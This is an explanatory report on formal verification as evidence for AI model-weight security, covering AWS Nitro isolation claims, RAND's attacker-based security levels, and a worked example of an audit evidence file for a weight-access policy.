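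AWS's presentation makes the evidence look broader than it is. A slide in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists the isolation engine's white paper under "Independent Validation of Our Claims", although AWS wrote the paper. The slide also describes the architecture as isolating "all AWS workloads", but the engine runs only on Graviton5 servers. It adds that a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group affirmed all of the Nitro System's security claims. NCC Group describes its task more narrowly, as checking claims about the design of Nitro's administrative interfaces and the processes for creating and managing them. It found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims, but the review predates the isolation engine by two years.

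None of these proofs covers customers who share a GPU. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build software for running language models with machine-checked guarantees. The British research agency ARIA funds the project, which involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL. It is partly concerned with failures of isolation between customers whose queries run on the same GPU. Keystone began recently, so it is not yet evidence that proving such isolation is practical.

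### Security levels for model weights

A company also has to decide how capable an attacker it wants to withstand. In its 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
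| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level institutions, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable institutions, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

A company can't reach a security level with one proof, because it has to defend every likely route of attack at that level. Checking access policies helps against any attacker who would use a permission granted by mistake. Attackers at levels 4 and 5 can also look for unknown flaws in the hypervisor, so a proof about isolation becomes more valuable. But they may also be able to tamper with the hardware, which the proof assumes is sound. In July 2026, RAND extended the approach to the ideas behind training, with five similar levels and 44 ways of attacking those ideas.

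RAND's August 2026 design for data centres that run finished models at level 5 includes verified protocols between partitions, and RAND proposes formal methods for other components that need high assurance. Designers would give each component as few features as possible, which makes it easier to verify. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants detailed design and prototyping to start now.

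### An evidence file for one claim

Suppose an AI company tells an auditor that only two roles, `train-prod` and `eval-prod`, can read its weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests how to judge formal evidence of this kind. The proof has to be sound and the tool trustworthy, the model has to match the real system, and a reader has to be able to trace the assumptions and see which critical properties the proof covers. The company's formal statement could be

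∀r. allowed(r) ∧ readsWeights(r) ⇒ role(r) ∈ {train-prod, eval-prod}

For every request *r*, if the combined policies allow it and it reads the weights, it comes from one of the two roles. The rest of the file might look like this:

| Item | Sample entry | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | The formula above, with every action that counts as reading | Try unusual cases, such as reading an old version of a file |
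| Configuration snapshot | All policies for the bucket, its encryption key and 212 roles, with a hash | Download the policies with a separate read-only login and compare |
| Tool and version | Policy translator 4.2, solver cvc5 1.3 | Plant errors in a copy of the policies, and repeat the check with another solver |
| Assumptions | The cloud provider enforces the policies correctly | Look through the access logs for reads by any other role |
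| Excluded paths | Copies outside the bucket, and weights in the memory of running machines | Search the storage inventory for other copies, and list who can log in to those machines |
| Time of check | 3 December 2026, 09:00 UTC | Compare it with the log of policy changes |
| Trigger for rechecking | Any change to a policy, role, key or tool, with a new result within five minutes | Make a harmless change and time the response |

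Downloading the policies independently matters most if the auditor doesn't fully trust the company, because a valid proof about an edited snapshot may not hold for the real system. The auditor can then use the access logs to check whether the model matches that system. One successful read by a third role would refute the claim, even if the solver had verified it. A log with no such read is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show permissions that nobody has used.

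An auditor can test the tool and the statement it checks together by planting errors in a copy of the policy that isn't in use, such as removing a deny statement or weakening the network condition. If the check catches all 20 errors that the auditor picked at random from a long list, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of the errors on that list. The result doesn't cover kinds of error that aren't on the list.

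Searching for copies is less reliable. Weights are large, so the auditor can ask for a list of every very large file outside the bucket. That list would miss a copy that someone had compressed or split.

A check's result applies only to the policies that were live when it ran. If the log shows a policy change at 09:20, the 09:00 result no longer supports any statement about the afternoon. A daily check has only a 1.4% chance of catching a permission that exists for 20 minutes at a random time. To support a claim about six months, the period a SOC 2 Type 2 report might cover, the company has to check every version of the policies that was live during those months. If the policies changed 40 times, that means checking 41 snapshots. A company that already checks each change before it takes effect only has to keep the results.

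The claim also covers only roles, so it would remain true even if 300 engineers could take on `train-prod`. The auditor should therefore ask for a second result that lists everyone who can obtain either role, directly or in several steps.

### Who could do the checking

An ordinary auditor can compare hashes and times, but may not notice that a formula leaves out old versions of a file. Someone trained in formal methods has to read the statement and the assumptions, though not every line of the proof. Laboratories that carry out high-level Common Criteria evaluations have such people, and an accounting firm could hire a specialist for this part of the work.

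Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI since autumn 2026. An evaluator who is there every week could check that a result is current and see what has changed. Whether the evaluators can check infrastructure depends on their agreements. Studying a model's behaviour requires access to the model and internal documents, but testing the evidence file also requires access to storage policies, role assignments, network settings and logs. Each company should state publicly whether its evaluators have this access, because readers may otherwise assume that "embedded" means they examine everything. Brundage et al. (2026) propose AI Assurance Levels for frontier AI audits, which could make differences in audit depth easier to report.

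Government could also take part. In the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues describe, a new US agency would inspect high-risk developers and run its own penetration tests. In a milder one, modelled on FedRAMP, developers that want to sell to the federal government would hire an outside assessor. Formal evidence would fit either regime, but the agency could more easily compel a company to hand over configurations it would rather keep private.

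A full list of roles, machines and excluded paths would help an attacker, so companies have a fair reason to keep it secret. Cedar's developers could publish their proofs because the language is open source and the proofs contain no customer's permissions. For a live cluster, a company could give the complete file to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the statement, the date, the kinds of assumption and the assessor's conclusion. In the published version, it could replace the role names with a count. It should not hide an entire category of excluded paths, because the public would read the claim as covering those paths.

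Loose wording can easily make a formal result sound broader than it is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, describes it as guaranteeing that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended". A few lines later, the agenda says more accurately that verification can't remove all risks but can secure substantial parts of vulnerable components. An auditor's summary should be limited in the same way. For example, the evidence file can support the claim "No policy allowed any role except these two to read files in this bucket on 3 December at 09:00", but not "The weights are provably secure", because the file excludes other copies of the weights and weights in memory.
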